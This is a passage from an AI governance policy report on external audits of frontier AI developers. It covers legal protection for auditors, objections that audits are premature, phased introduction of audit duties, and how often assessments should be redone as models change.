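Legal risk may also keep assessors away from the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have much less money than developers, and that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practices. The protection should not cover negligence, because victims of a careless audit might then have nobody to sue.

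### Standards that aren't ready

Business groups have argued for years that compulsory audits would be premature. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* records that TechNet, a technology industry association, made this argument about AI audits. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce called a register of AI auditors premature, according to an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). Critics without a commercial interest have similar concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one proposed set of audit duties as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

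They are right that an auditor can't give a reliable opinion on whether safeguards are adequate when nobody agrees what "adequate" means. But interface, a European think tank, replies that the EU requires yearly audits of large online platforms even though that field is also young. Those audits have been useful but flawed, partly because companies supplied some of the criteria. This is a reason to introduce duties in phases:

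- In the first year, developers would disclose who assesses them and who pays, and outsiders would check the developers' factual claims against their records. Neither requires a technical standard.
- Meanwhile, a public institute would test assessors on models with planted flaws, and independent experts would write criteria for judging safeguards.
- Opinions on whether safeguards are adequate would become compulsory only once those criteria exist, and assignment would begin in each specialty once enough firms had qualified.

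Public bodies may have to do more of the auditing early on. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, health care and several other fields, what public bodies learned from continued access to information helped them write more standardized guidelines, and over time private auditors took over some of the work. Waiting for complete standards before anyone audits could therefore delay the standards.

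### Models that change faster than assessments

Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an AAL-2 audit that takes four months could describe an outdated model by the time it is published. The danger can also change between releases. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

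Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, those about security and monitoring systems more slowly, and those about governance slowest. Assessors could review governance once a year, test a model before each major release, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in between. For urgent questions, a rapid review with a narrow scope takes six to eight weeks.

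Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to expire when one of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new assessment. The novelty questions could provide a starting point. If every answer is no, internal auditors could approve the update, and an outsider would later check a random sample of these approvals. If any answer is yes, the developer would have to wait for the more independent assessor before releasing it.
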